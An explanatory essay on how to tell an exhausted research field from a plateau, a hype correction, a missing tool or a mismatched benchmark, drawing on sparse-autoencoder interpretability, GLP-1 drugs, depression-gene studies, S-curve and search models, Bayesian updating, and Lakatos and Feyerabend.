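# Telling an exhausted research field from a temporary plateau or a fall in hype

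## Four explanations for a research field that has stalled

A research field stalls when its results fall short of its earlier ones, or of what people expected from it, whatever the cause. Some stalled fields have few results left to find. Others are on a plateau, a level period followed by renewed progress within the same approach, sometimes decades later. The best-known recovery is that of neural networks, the technology behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI researchers had abandoned them by about 1970, but they have dominated the field since 2012. Philosophers, historians and statisticians have worked on how to tell whether a field is exhausted or only paused while it is still stalled.

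### Leaving too early and staying too long

Funders face this question when they decide how to divide a budget. In 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at $300,000 to $1 million a project. It called the programme a pilot and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment. It excluded research on how to train sparse autoencoders, a once-fashionable tool for reading a model's internal activity, unless the work measured effects on monitoring or steering the model. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and its accompanying guide covered 21 research directions that would compete for the money.

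Researchers make the same choice with their own time. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team said they were giving basic work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. They also admitted that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

Leaving a field too early can mean missing a major advance, as the history of the hormone GLP-1 suggests. In the early 1990s several groups showed that it worked in diabetic patients; in one study a 30-minute infusion tripled their insulin and lowered their blood sugar. But half of any dose disappeared from the blood within one to two minutes, so a patient would have needed a drip. *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs* describes engineering a stable version as the formidable challenge that remained. Regulators approved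 the first drug of this type in 2005, according to the timeline in *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes*. A company that quit in 1995 for this understandable reason would have missed a class of drugs that transformed the treatment of obesity.

Research on "depression genes" shows the opposite error. Researchers picked genes they suspected on biological grounds and looked in them for variants associated with depression. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review, counts more than 1,500 such studies on more than 200 genes, with conflicting results and samples mostly too small to detect weak effects. In 2013, *The Genetics of Major Depression* had already found many publications but few robust findings. A later study of 620,000 people, described in CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), found that the 18 most-studied genes had no stronger link to depression than genes chosen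 at random. An expert panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health advised researchers to abandon the approach.

The second kind of waste is much easier to see, because we can count 1,500 studies but not the drugs that a closed laboratory might have made. Histories of failed fields therefore tend to record researchers staying too long better than they record researchers leaving too early.

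### The explanations

A field has reached *saturation* when further work of any available kind would yield little, because researchers have already found most of what the approach can give. That total may have been large or small. With the depression genes, for example, there was little to find from the start.

In a *hype correction*, attention and expectations fall while research still produces results at its usual rate. Similarly, a restaurant may lose its queue a month after a glowing review even though its food hasn't changed. The consultancy Gartner popularized this pattern with its "hype cycle", a curve of expectations for new technologies.

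Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the approach. A *missing tool* is an algorithm, a material, a body of data or an amount of computing power that the approach needs to advance. Even if the approach is sound, more work on it won't make up for the missing tool.

Finally, the field may be making progress that nobody is measuring. In a *benchmark mismatch*, a test misses this progress because it measures something the approach is not suited to. For example, timing swimmers on a running track would not show how much a year of lessons had improved their swimming.

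Several of these explanations can hold at once. A saturated field usually loses its audience too, and a field that lacks a tool may also be using a poor test. Saturation and a missing tool are especially easy to confuse, since in both cases more of the same work brings little. Unlike a saturated field, though, a field that lacks a tool still has discoveries left to make.

### Attention, results and returns

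Arguments about stalled fields often confuse three quantities: attention, results and returns per unit of effort. Attention is the interest a field draws, in papers, money and press. Results are what the field produces, such as test scores, discoveries and working treatments. Returns per unit of effort are the gain in results divided by the researchers, money or time spent on it. Money can count as both attention and effort, because a grant is a sign of interest and also pays for work. The invented figures below therefore use press articles for attention and researchers for effort.

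| Field | Year | Press articles (attention) | Full-time researchers (effort) | Confirmed discoveries that year (results) | Discoveries per researcher (returns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 400 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| A | 5 | 200 | 120 | 24 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 | 300 | 150 | 15 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| C | 5 | 300 | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |

In field A, press attention halves while discoveries rise and each researcher stays as productive as before. This is a pure hype correction. In field B, press attention triples while discoveries fall. Someone who counted only articles and researchers could not tell B from C, although C produces twice as many discoveries by year 5. Field C is the most debatable case. Its results are growing, and a newspaper would call it a success, but an extra researcher now adds less than one did at the start.

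Real fields rarely have such a table. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and lists more than 40 outputs. Dividing the outputs by the researchers gives papers per researcher, but this doesn't measure returns, because some of the listed papers report that the method failed.

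### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and baselines

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Neural networks include the perceptron of 1958, an early one, and the language models behind today's chatbots.

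As a language model processes text, its units produce long lists of numbers called activations. A single unit seldom corresponds to a single idea. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and fits in more directions than it has units by letting them overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are present at once, it should be possible to work out which ones.

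A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations *x* and gives every dictionary entry a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active entries to rebuild the original:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

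Here *dᵢ* is the direction of entry *i*, *fᵢ(x)* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt version, which keeps the description accurate, and the total strength of the active entries, which keeps it short. Researchers work out what an entry means after training, from the texts that activate it, without having specified any concepts in advance.

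*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Entry number 31,164,353 in the paper's largest dictionary is active on both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Anthropic briefly released a version of the model with this entry's activation increased. It talked about the bridge constantly, as agarriga recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

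The three dictionaries in the study had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a meaningful dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no training of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

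A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe can then detect that property in new activations. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels or question chosen in advance. This is much of its appeal, but it also makes the results hard to evaluate, because there is no list of the concepts inside a language model to check them against.

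For this reason, Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a downstream task, a practical task that can be defined without mentioning the method under test. The task was to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks that were absent from the training examples. The baseline, the simpler or standard method that a new method has to beat, was the linear probe. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took this and a growing number of other negative results as its starting point.

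A weak baseline can make a stalled field look healthy for years. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several uses for which sparse autoencoders at first looked promising, but then got similar results with simpler techniques. The blog post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that apparent gains generally disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

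### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations fit the same disappointing record, so the record alone is not enough to distinguish them. They differ in what they predict will happen next. The table gives the prediction of each explanation, assuming it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | New data | A better-matched test | A new outside tool | Added effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
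| Saturation | Few new findings | Still little progress | Little gain within the approach | Little gain; returns keep falling |
| Hype correction | Findings at the ordinary rate | Steady progress, as on the old test | Perhaps a gain, but progress does not depend on it | Gains roughly in proportion |
| Missing tool | Little gain, unless data is the missing tool | Still little progress | A marked jump | Little gain until the tool arrives, unless the effort goes into building it |
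| Benchmark mismatch | Gains that the old test does not register | Progress appears at once, even in work already done | No particular change on the old test | Gains that only the better test registers |

A better-matched test is often the easiest check, because researchers can apply it to existing work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends starting with a linear probe when the property to predict is already known. It finds a stronger case for an autoencoder when a reusable vocabulary of concepts helps with discovery or with comparison across many questions. Predicting a known property may therefore be the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. But defenders of any failing method can blame a mismatched test, and the claim only becomes evidence once they name a better test and the method beats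 a strong baseline on it.

Saturation and a missing tool have almost the same entries in three columns, and only the arrival of the tool separates them cleanly. Until then, much depends on how precisely its advocates can describe what is missing. GLP-1 researchers knew they needed a molecule that survived longer than two minutes, and by 1995 the enzyme that destroyed the natural one had been identified. Defenders of the depression genes could also say what was missing, which was larger samples, since most of their studies were too small. But the favoured genes did no better than random ones in a sample of 620,000 people. This is the result expected under saturation in the first column, and it is strong evidence against the idea that the approach had only lacked data.

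Falling returns to added effort can be hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues found that about 35% of the entries in their middle dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 65% in their largest. The largest dictionary was about eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many active entries. However, the researchers expected better training to reduce the number of inactive entries, and the figures don't rule that out. More generally, according to the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a search for a grammatical distinction may fail because of the part of the model examined, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder.

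Some cases fit more than one explanation, which makes the table even harder to apply. The blogger agarriga calls the loss of enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders an overcorrection, which is a claim about hype. But he also suggests that they may start to work once someone finds a better theory of how models represent concepts, which is a claim about a missing tool. If both are right, added effort should bring modest gains now and large ones later. A pilot like the one by Schmidt Sciences can measure the modest gains at a tolerable cost. If it finds none, the funder will know that more of the same work is a poor investment, but not whether the field is exhausted or still lacks a tool it needs.

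## What a run of disappointing results can show: a probability model

Suppose a funder's pilot finds no gains, and three more pilots find none either. How strongly this suggests that the field is exhausted depends on how healthy fields progress. Forecasters often assume that results follow an S-shaped curve, and some economists model research as a random search. Under both models, a field with much left to discover can have long periods of little progress. The funder can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to work out which of the four explanations the failures make less likely.

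### Fitting a curve to past results

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic:

$$S(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha (t - t_0)}}$$

Here *S(t)* is the result in year *t*, *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* is the midpoint (the year in which results reach half the ceiling) and *α* is the growth rate. A rumour spreads through a school in roughly this way, slowly while few pupils know it, fastest when half do, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell.

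In one invented field, results follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint in year 5 and a growth rate of 1. A second field has the same rise, followed by another logistic rise with a ceiling of 40 points, a midpoint in year 20 and the same growth rate.

| Year | One rise | Two rises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | less than 0.001 |
| 10 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.002 |
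| 15 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 60.0 | 99.7 | 39.7 |

In year 10 the second rise adds 0.002 points. No real test is that precise, so no analysis of the results up to then could tell the two fields apart, even though one is finished and the other has 40% of its eventual results still to come. If scores typically vary by about a point from one measurement to the next, the difference is still within the noise in year 16 and begins to show in year 17.

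Better data from the first ten years would only make the forecaster more certain of the ceiling of 60. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error on the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. But the rule assumes a single curve, and in the example the second field ends up 67% above the fitted ceiling.

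S-curve fits also tend to be too pessimistic. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) drew on more than two decades of fitting them to warn that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling. He makes several fits and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling to correct for this, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. This bias would make a field that is only slowing down look closer to saturation than it is.

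Modis also describes successive curves, in which new technologies replace old ones. By his calculation, the transition is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. In the invented field, the first rise is 90% complete early in year 7, but the second doesn't reach 3% until the middle of year 16, so the field stalls for the nine years in between.

He defends forecasting by arguing that a curve holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred while the data were accumulating. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout that period, the curve already allows for more of them. This supports forecasting for a field that has regularly acquired new tools, but not for one that has yet to acquire its first.

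A curve can also flatten because of what people chose to work on. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) compares two electric-car companies that both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the existing battery and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after more than $1 billion of investment. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and kept developing the battery. Lithium-ion costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Anyone who had judged the battery by Better Place's results would have mistaken a business decision for a technical limit. Progress also need not be smooth. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reports better predictions from a model in which progress comes in irregular steps with waits between them.

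A recent dispute about AI shows how quickly a good fit can fail. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with 50% success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found a midpoint of June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. They warned that this comparison was unfair because they had fitted the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its logarithm.

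They also tried a model with two rises, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. These rises multiply each other, unlike those in the invented field. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing until the last midpoint and then levels off. A series of separate technologies, each with its own ceiling, can therefore look like one exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. When the researchers fitted the model to the data, the midpoint for reasoning fell in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and flattened afterwards. The researchers wrote that data alone could not rule out either forecast.

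Progress did not flatten. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Anthropic's test scores had begun rising faster around October 2025, four months after the midpoint of the single logistic curve. Results on practical work are less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the length of task that AI could handle grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

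Ge and colleagues had forecast a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research, and a defender of the two-rise model could count that as a third rise. The defence is reasonable, but if every new spurt counts as another rise, continued growth can never refute the model, and the only thing left to forecast is when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

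### Searching a fixed pool of ideas

A simple model of research as random search produces falling returns per unit of effort from the first attempt. Falling returns therefore don't by themselves show that a field is exhausted, even though they look like more direct evidence of exhaustion than a flattening curve.

In this model each new idea is a random draw from a fixed pool, with some level of quality, and an idea only counts as progress if it beats all earlier ones. The first idea is automatically a record. The second beats it with probability 1/2. In general the best of the first *n* ideas is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the latest one is 1/*n*. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

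$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

Ten attempts produce about 2.9 records on average, a hundred produce 5.2 and a thousand produce 7.5. Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore adds about 0.69 records (the natural logarithm of 2). Records per attempt fall from 0.29 over the first ten attempts to 0.0026 over the last nine hundred.

This decline doesn't show how many ideas are left. If the pool held exactly 1,000 ideas, the chance of a record would be 1/500 at the 500th draw and 1/1,000 at the last, the same as in an infinite pool. The field would be exhausted after the last draw, but its rate of discovery would not have shown that the end was near.

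The model also shows how long a healthy field can go without success. After *n* attempts, the chance that the next *m* bring no record is *n*/(*n* + *m*), because this happens only if the best of all *n* + *m* attempts is among the first *n*. A field that doubles its total number of attempts therefore still has an even chance of finding nothing better. Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that the expected wait for the next record is infinite. Many waits are short, but very long ones are common enough to push up the average without limit.

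*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses this kind of search to explain why the number of patents a year in the United States hardly changed over forty years, even though the number of industrial researchers rose sharply. In the model, an invention earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique for making the same product. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), shows that the number of patents in a year is therefore proportional to that year's research divided by all the research done so far. With a constant number of researchers, a field would produce half as many patents in its twentieth year as in its tenth. To keep patents level, research has to grow at a steady percentage rate, which is roughly what happened.

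Kortum also had to explain why productivity kept rising at a steady rate when patents did not become more frequent. This requires each patent to improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average. He showed that this happens only with Pareto distributions, in which very large values are rare but not extremely rare, as with personal fortunes. If ideas follow one of these distributions, productivity grows in proportion to growth in the total stock of research. In Kortum's model, researchers therefore find it harder and harder to make a discovery, while productivity keeps growing at the same rate.

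The number of records is the same for every such pool, but their size is not. A formula in Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, relates the best idea so far to the number of draws. Consider three pools, and double the number of draws from 100 to 200:

- If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the typical best rises from 99 to 99.5. Each doubling halves the distance to the ceiling.
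- If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the best rises from about 46 to 53, and each further doubling adds another 7 points.
- In a Pareto pool where the chance of exceeding a quality *q* is 1/*q*², the best rises from 10 to about 14. Each doubling multiplies it by 1.4.

Only the first pool is close to saturation in any useful sense. Counting breakthroughs would not distinguish it from the other two, because each doubling of the number of attempts brings an average of 0.69 breakthroughs in each pool. The size of the breakthroughs would reveal the difference, but a thousand attempts yield only seven or eight to compare.

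If a new instrument opens a pool of ideas that were out of reach before, the count of draws starts again. The first idea drawn is the best so far from that pool and the second has an even chance of beating it, so returns look high again. Whether these ideas also beat the old records depends on the quality of the new pool. Jones describes a milder version in which ideas are recipes made from a list of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations, since each can be included or left out, and an eleventh adds 1,024 more. Most of the new combinations will be useless (Jones quotes the economist George Akerlof's example of chicken ice cream), but trying them all brings another 0.69 records on average.

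Records that fall more often than growth in the number of attempts would predict can be a sign that the pool is improving. Krug recounts an attempt to explain the frequency of Olympic records by population growth alone. If the number of potential athletes grows by 8% between Games, the probability that a given record is broken at each Games should be about 0.07. Athletes broke records far more often than that, which suggested that they were also getting better. By the same logic, a research field that keeps beating its records more often than its growth in effort would predict is probably drawing on more than a fixed pool.

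Unlike the blind searchers in this model, real researchers try promising ideas early, which makes returns fall faster than the model predicts, and learn from their failures, which makes returns fall more slowly. Kortum left out this learning for simplicity and suggested that future versions let successful research improve the pool itself. The decline he set out to explain is also in dispute. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents per unit of research input are increasing. The model is still a useful standard of comparison because it shows how steeply returns can fall when nothing is wrong.

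### What four failures do to four explanations

Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each explanation, called its prior. It multiplies each prior by the chance that the explanation gave to what actually happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(E_i \mid F) = \frac{P(E_i)\,P(F \mid E_i)}{\sum_j P(E_j)\,P(F \mid E_j)}$$

Here *Eᵢ* is one of the four explanations and *F* is a failed test. A test is an attempt to get a gain that the approach has not yet delivered, and it fails if no gain appears. The calculation below assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true.

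The numbers in this model are invented. The prior probabilities are 0.4 for saturation, 0.3 for a missing tool, 0.2 for benchmark mismatch and 0.1 for hype correction. A test fails with probability 0.95 in a saturated field, since there may still be an occasional find, and with probability 0.9 if a tool is missing or the benchmark is mismatched. In a hype correction, the field is working normally and half of its tests fail, the same chance as in the search model when a field doubles its total effort.

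After one failure, the products are 0.38, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.88, gives the third row of the table. The last two rows cover the case where researchers follow four failures with one better-matched test. This test fails with probability 0.3 if the old benchmark was the problem, and otherwise has the same chances of failing as before.

| | Saturation | Missing tool | Benchmark mismatch | Hype correction |
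|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a test fails | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After one failure | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| After four independent failures | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Then a success on the better-matched test | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Then a failure on the better-matched test | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Four failures nearly rule out a hype correction, but they barely distinguish between the other three explanations. Each failure is 1.9 times as likely under saturation as under a hype correction, which gives a factor of 13 after four failures. Each is only 1.06 times as likely under saturation as under a missing tool, which gives a factor of 1.24 after four. Starting from these priors, it would take 38 independent failures to make saturation ten times as likely as a missing tool, and few fields would fund that many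 tests.

A fifth failure on the old benchmark would raise the probability of saturation from 0.49 to 0.51. For the same effort, the better-matched test would raise the probability of benchmark mismatch to 0.70 if it succeeded and lower it to 0.07 if it failed. It has only about a one in five chance of success, so a funder who chose projects on that basis might turn it down, even though its result would be much more informative than another failure on the old benchmark.

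But even a failure on the better-matched test leaves the relative probabilities of saturation and a missing tool roughly unchanged. Suppose instead that the tool arrives after the original four failures. Tests using it would fail with probability 0.2 if it was what the field had lacked, and the other failure probabilities stay the same. A success would raise the probability of the missing-tool explanation to 0.83. A failure would lower it to 0.08 and raise the probability of saturation to 0.66, provided that this was the tool people had been waiting for.

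### Shared flaws, weak tests and unpublished results

The calculation assumes that, under any one explanation, the four failures are independent, so the result of one test doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. But real studies often share data, software or a method of analysis. Four studies of sparse autoencoders that all relied on one badly trained dictionary would be closer to one failure than to four. If all four count as one, the probability of saturation rises only to 0.43, and the probability of hype correction stays at 0.06.

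Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the four tests share a flaw that makes them all fail whatever the state of the field, and that each test on its own is as likely to fail as before. The probability of saturation is then 0.47, and that of a hype correction is 0.04. The possibility of a shared flaw most weakens the conclusion that had seemed safest, that the results favor saturation over a hype correction. The four failures together are now only 2.7 times as likely under saturation as under a hype correction, instead of 13 times. A fifth test with fresh data and a different method would therefore be more informative than several repeats.

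A weak test distorts the calculation in a similar way. Even in a healthy field, a study may be so small that it has a 0.9 probability of missing a real gain. Four such failures leave the probability of hype correction at 0.09, almost where it started, but a reader who mistook them for strong tests would put it at 0.01. In the search model, an effort one-tenth the size of all previous work has about a 0.9 probability of finding nothing. For the depression genes, likewise, the failure in 620,000 people was strong evidence, while a small study that found nothing added little.

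Selective publication can mislead in either direction. Suppose researchers ran six tests and published only the four failures, perhaps because disappointment had become the more interesting story. Including the two successes lowers the probability of saturation to 0.14 and raises that of hype correction to 0.28. During a boom, the missing studies are more likely to be failures. If six more failures had gone unpublished, making ten in all, including them would raise the probability of saturation by 0.09, to 0.58. The two hidden successes have a larger effect, lowering it by 0.35, because a success is very unlikely in a saturated field. Unpublished successes are therefore especially worth looking for when judging whether a field is exhausted. Registering tests before running them would make those successes much easier to find.

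### Where the starting probabilities come from

The prior could come from the base rate, the share of comparable stalled fields that later revived, but it is hard to decide which fields are comparable. Knowledge of the field itself can be a better guide. The GLP-1 researchers could name the property their drug lacked and measure it, which justified a higher prior for a missing tool than a general hope that something would turn up would have. Expert surveys are a third source, though the people who know a field best have usually either staked their careers on it or left it.

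Two observers can reasonably start from different probabilities. Suppose an optimist gives a missing tool 0.6, saturation 0.1 and benchmark mismatch 0.2, while a pessimist gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the two agree on everything else. After the four independent failures, both put hype correction at 0.01, but the optimist puts saturation at 0.13 and the pessimist puts it at 0.81. Both saturation estimates have moved only slightly, so the failures have done almost nothing to settle the disagreement.

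The chances of failure are also open to dispute. If a field without its tool would fail 95% of its tests, the same as a saturated one, then no number of failures would change the relative probability of the two explanations. An advocate who blames every failure on a missing tool is in this position, so the failures can't count for or against the approach.

The priors matter much less when the explanations predict different results. If the better-matched test succeeds after the four failures, the optimist's probability for benchmark mismatch rises to 0.66 and the pessimist's to 0.55. Both would then consider mismatch the most likely explanation, even though they started with opposite views and disagreed throughout the four failures.

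## When it is rational to give up a research programme

Optimists and pessimists may never agree on why a field has stalled, but they still have to decide whether to keep working in it. Philosophers of science have argued about this decision since the 1960s, usually in terms of research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories or methods that share core assumptions and that researchers develop over years.

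### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The best-known account comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). He divided a programme into a hard core, the assumptions its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they change when an observation doesn't fit. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

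Since supporters can rescue almost any theory in this way, Lakatos set two conditions for changes to the belt. Each change must predict something new, and occasionally one of these predictions must come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust their theories to facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers predicted that workers would become poorer, then explained why living standards had risen instead.

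Failed predictions alone don't show that a programme is degenerating. Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers looked for an unseen planet that would explain this but never found one. They treated the orbit as an ordinary unsolved puzzle for decades, until Einstein's theory explained it. For Lakatos, the only objective reason to drop a programme is a rival that explains the programme's past successes and also predicts new facts. Linear probes don't meet this standard as a rival to sparse autoencoders, because probes can't be used to search for unknown concepts.

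He also once believed that programmes have a natural saturation point, but later wrote that nobody can predict or detect a limit to the theories people will invent. His later view seems too strong. A limit may exist even if nobody can locate it in advance, and inventing more theories would not have made the favoured depression genes important.

Lakatos's own example of a programme that recovered began in 1815, when the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, as if hydrogen were the building block of every atom. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and in trying to prove it they overturned one accepted theory of chemical purification after another. But some exceptions remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the theory baseless, while his colleague Marignac thought imperfect methods could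 still explain the differences.

The answer came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's group, which studied radioactivity. Atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction. About three-quarters of natural chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives the average of 35.5. No chemical method could have separated the two kinds. Prout's programme had lacked the tool it needed for almost a century, and his followers had been looking for it in chemistry instead of physics.

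Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He admitted that he had tidied up the history, since Prout denied any exceptions and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36. The case also supports patience less than it seems to, because by Lakatos's own account the decisive step was a by-product of a distant programme. Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy compared the chemists' precise measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. A funder who stopped paying for such measurements in 1860 might have lost very little, even though the idea behind them later succeeded.

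### The missing time limit

Lakatos allowed research programmes long periods of poor results and judged them only with hindsight. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Otherwise it forbids nothing, because an apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But he also asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" and argued that a standard with a time limit is open to nearly the same criticism as the rule Lakatos wanted to replace, under which a single contrary observation is enough to reject a theory.

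A fifty-year limit would have ended Prout's programme in 1865, nearly half a century too soon. A hundred-year limit would have saved it, but would also have kept every worthless programme alive for a century. Similarly, the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, lagged behind its rival for decades before it led to new discoveries about atoms in 1905.

Feyerabend also explained why a sound theory can fail its tests for so long. To test Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, astronomers needed theories of the atmosphere, of moving bodies and of how people see through telescopes. Nobody could expect all of these to be ready when Copernicus made his claim. A failed test may therefore show only that the theory doesn't yet fit the rest of science. Experiments can also mislead. Physicists took about 25 years to explain why one repetition of the Michelson–Morley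 experiment, a test of how light travels, gave a conflicting result.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor public record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. But he expected them to play it mostly in private, and thought journal editors should reject their papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

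This is a clear instruction to a funder, but the original difficulty remains. A foundation has to decide by a certain date whether a programme is degenerating, and Lakatos left this to common sense, with a right of appeal. Refusing money also does more harm in some fields than in others. A chemist with his own laboratory could go on weighing chlorine without a grant, but refusing money to a team that needs expensive computing power ends its programme. Yet Lakatos had argued that a poor record alone doesn't justify eliminating a programme.

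The demand for an honest record is more useful, because a funder can make it a condition of a grant. Researchers would write down their predictions before each test and publish every result. Suppose a method loses to its baseline and its supporters blame poor training. The funder could ask them to predict how much the method would improve with better training, and by when. If they were right, the programme would be progressing by Lakatos's test. If they kept offering explanations without new predictions, the funder would have good evidence of degeneration, but no rule for how many such explanations to accept.

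### Stagnant programmes

Some programmes make no progress because nobody can carry out the necessary tests. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposed a third, neutral category for them. A programme is stagnant if it meets four criteria:

1. It has gone without confirmed predictions for so long that its own researchers regard this as a sign of crisis.
2. It has no promising rival.
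3. The obstacle is a limit on experiments, money or human intelligence, rather than a bad theory, a badly posed question or a faulty method.
4. Success would be too valuable to give up.

The acceptable wait depends on the discipline. One limit Branahl suggests is the remaining lifetime of the people who formulated the theory. He does not count saturated programmes, which have already found everything there was to find, as stagnant, and thinks researchers should simply leave them. His stagnant programmes are thus close to fields that lack a tool.

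His main example is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model, the well-tested theory of the known particles. Since the 1970s physicists have proposed at least a hundred extensions to it, and experiments have confirmed none. Some of the predicted particles may only appear at energies of around a million billion gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Present colliders reach roughly 10,000 GeV. A successor costing about $20 billion might reach 100,000 GeV in some forty years. Branahl's very generous estimate for another technology is 10 million GeV, which is still too low by a factor of a hundred million.

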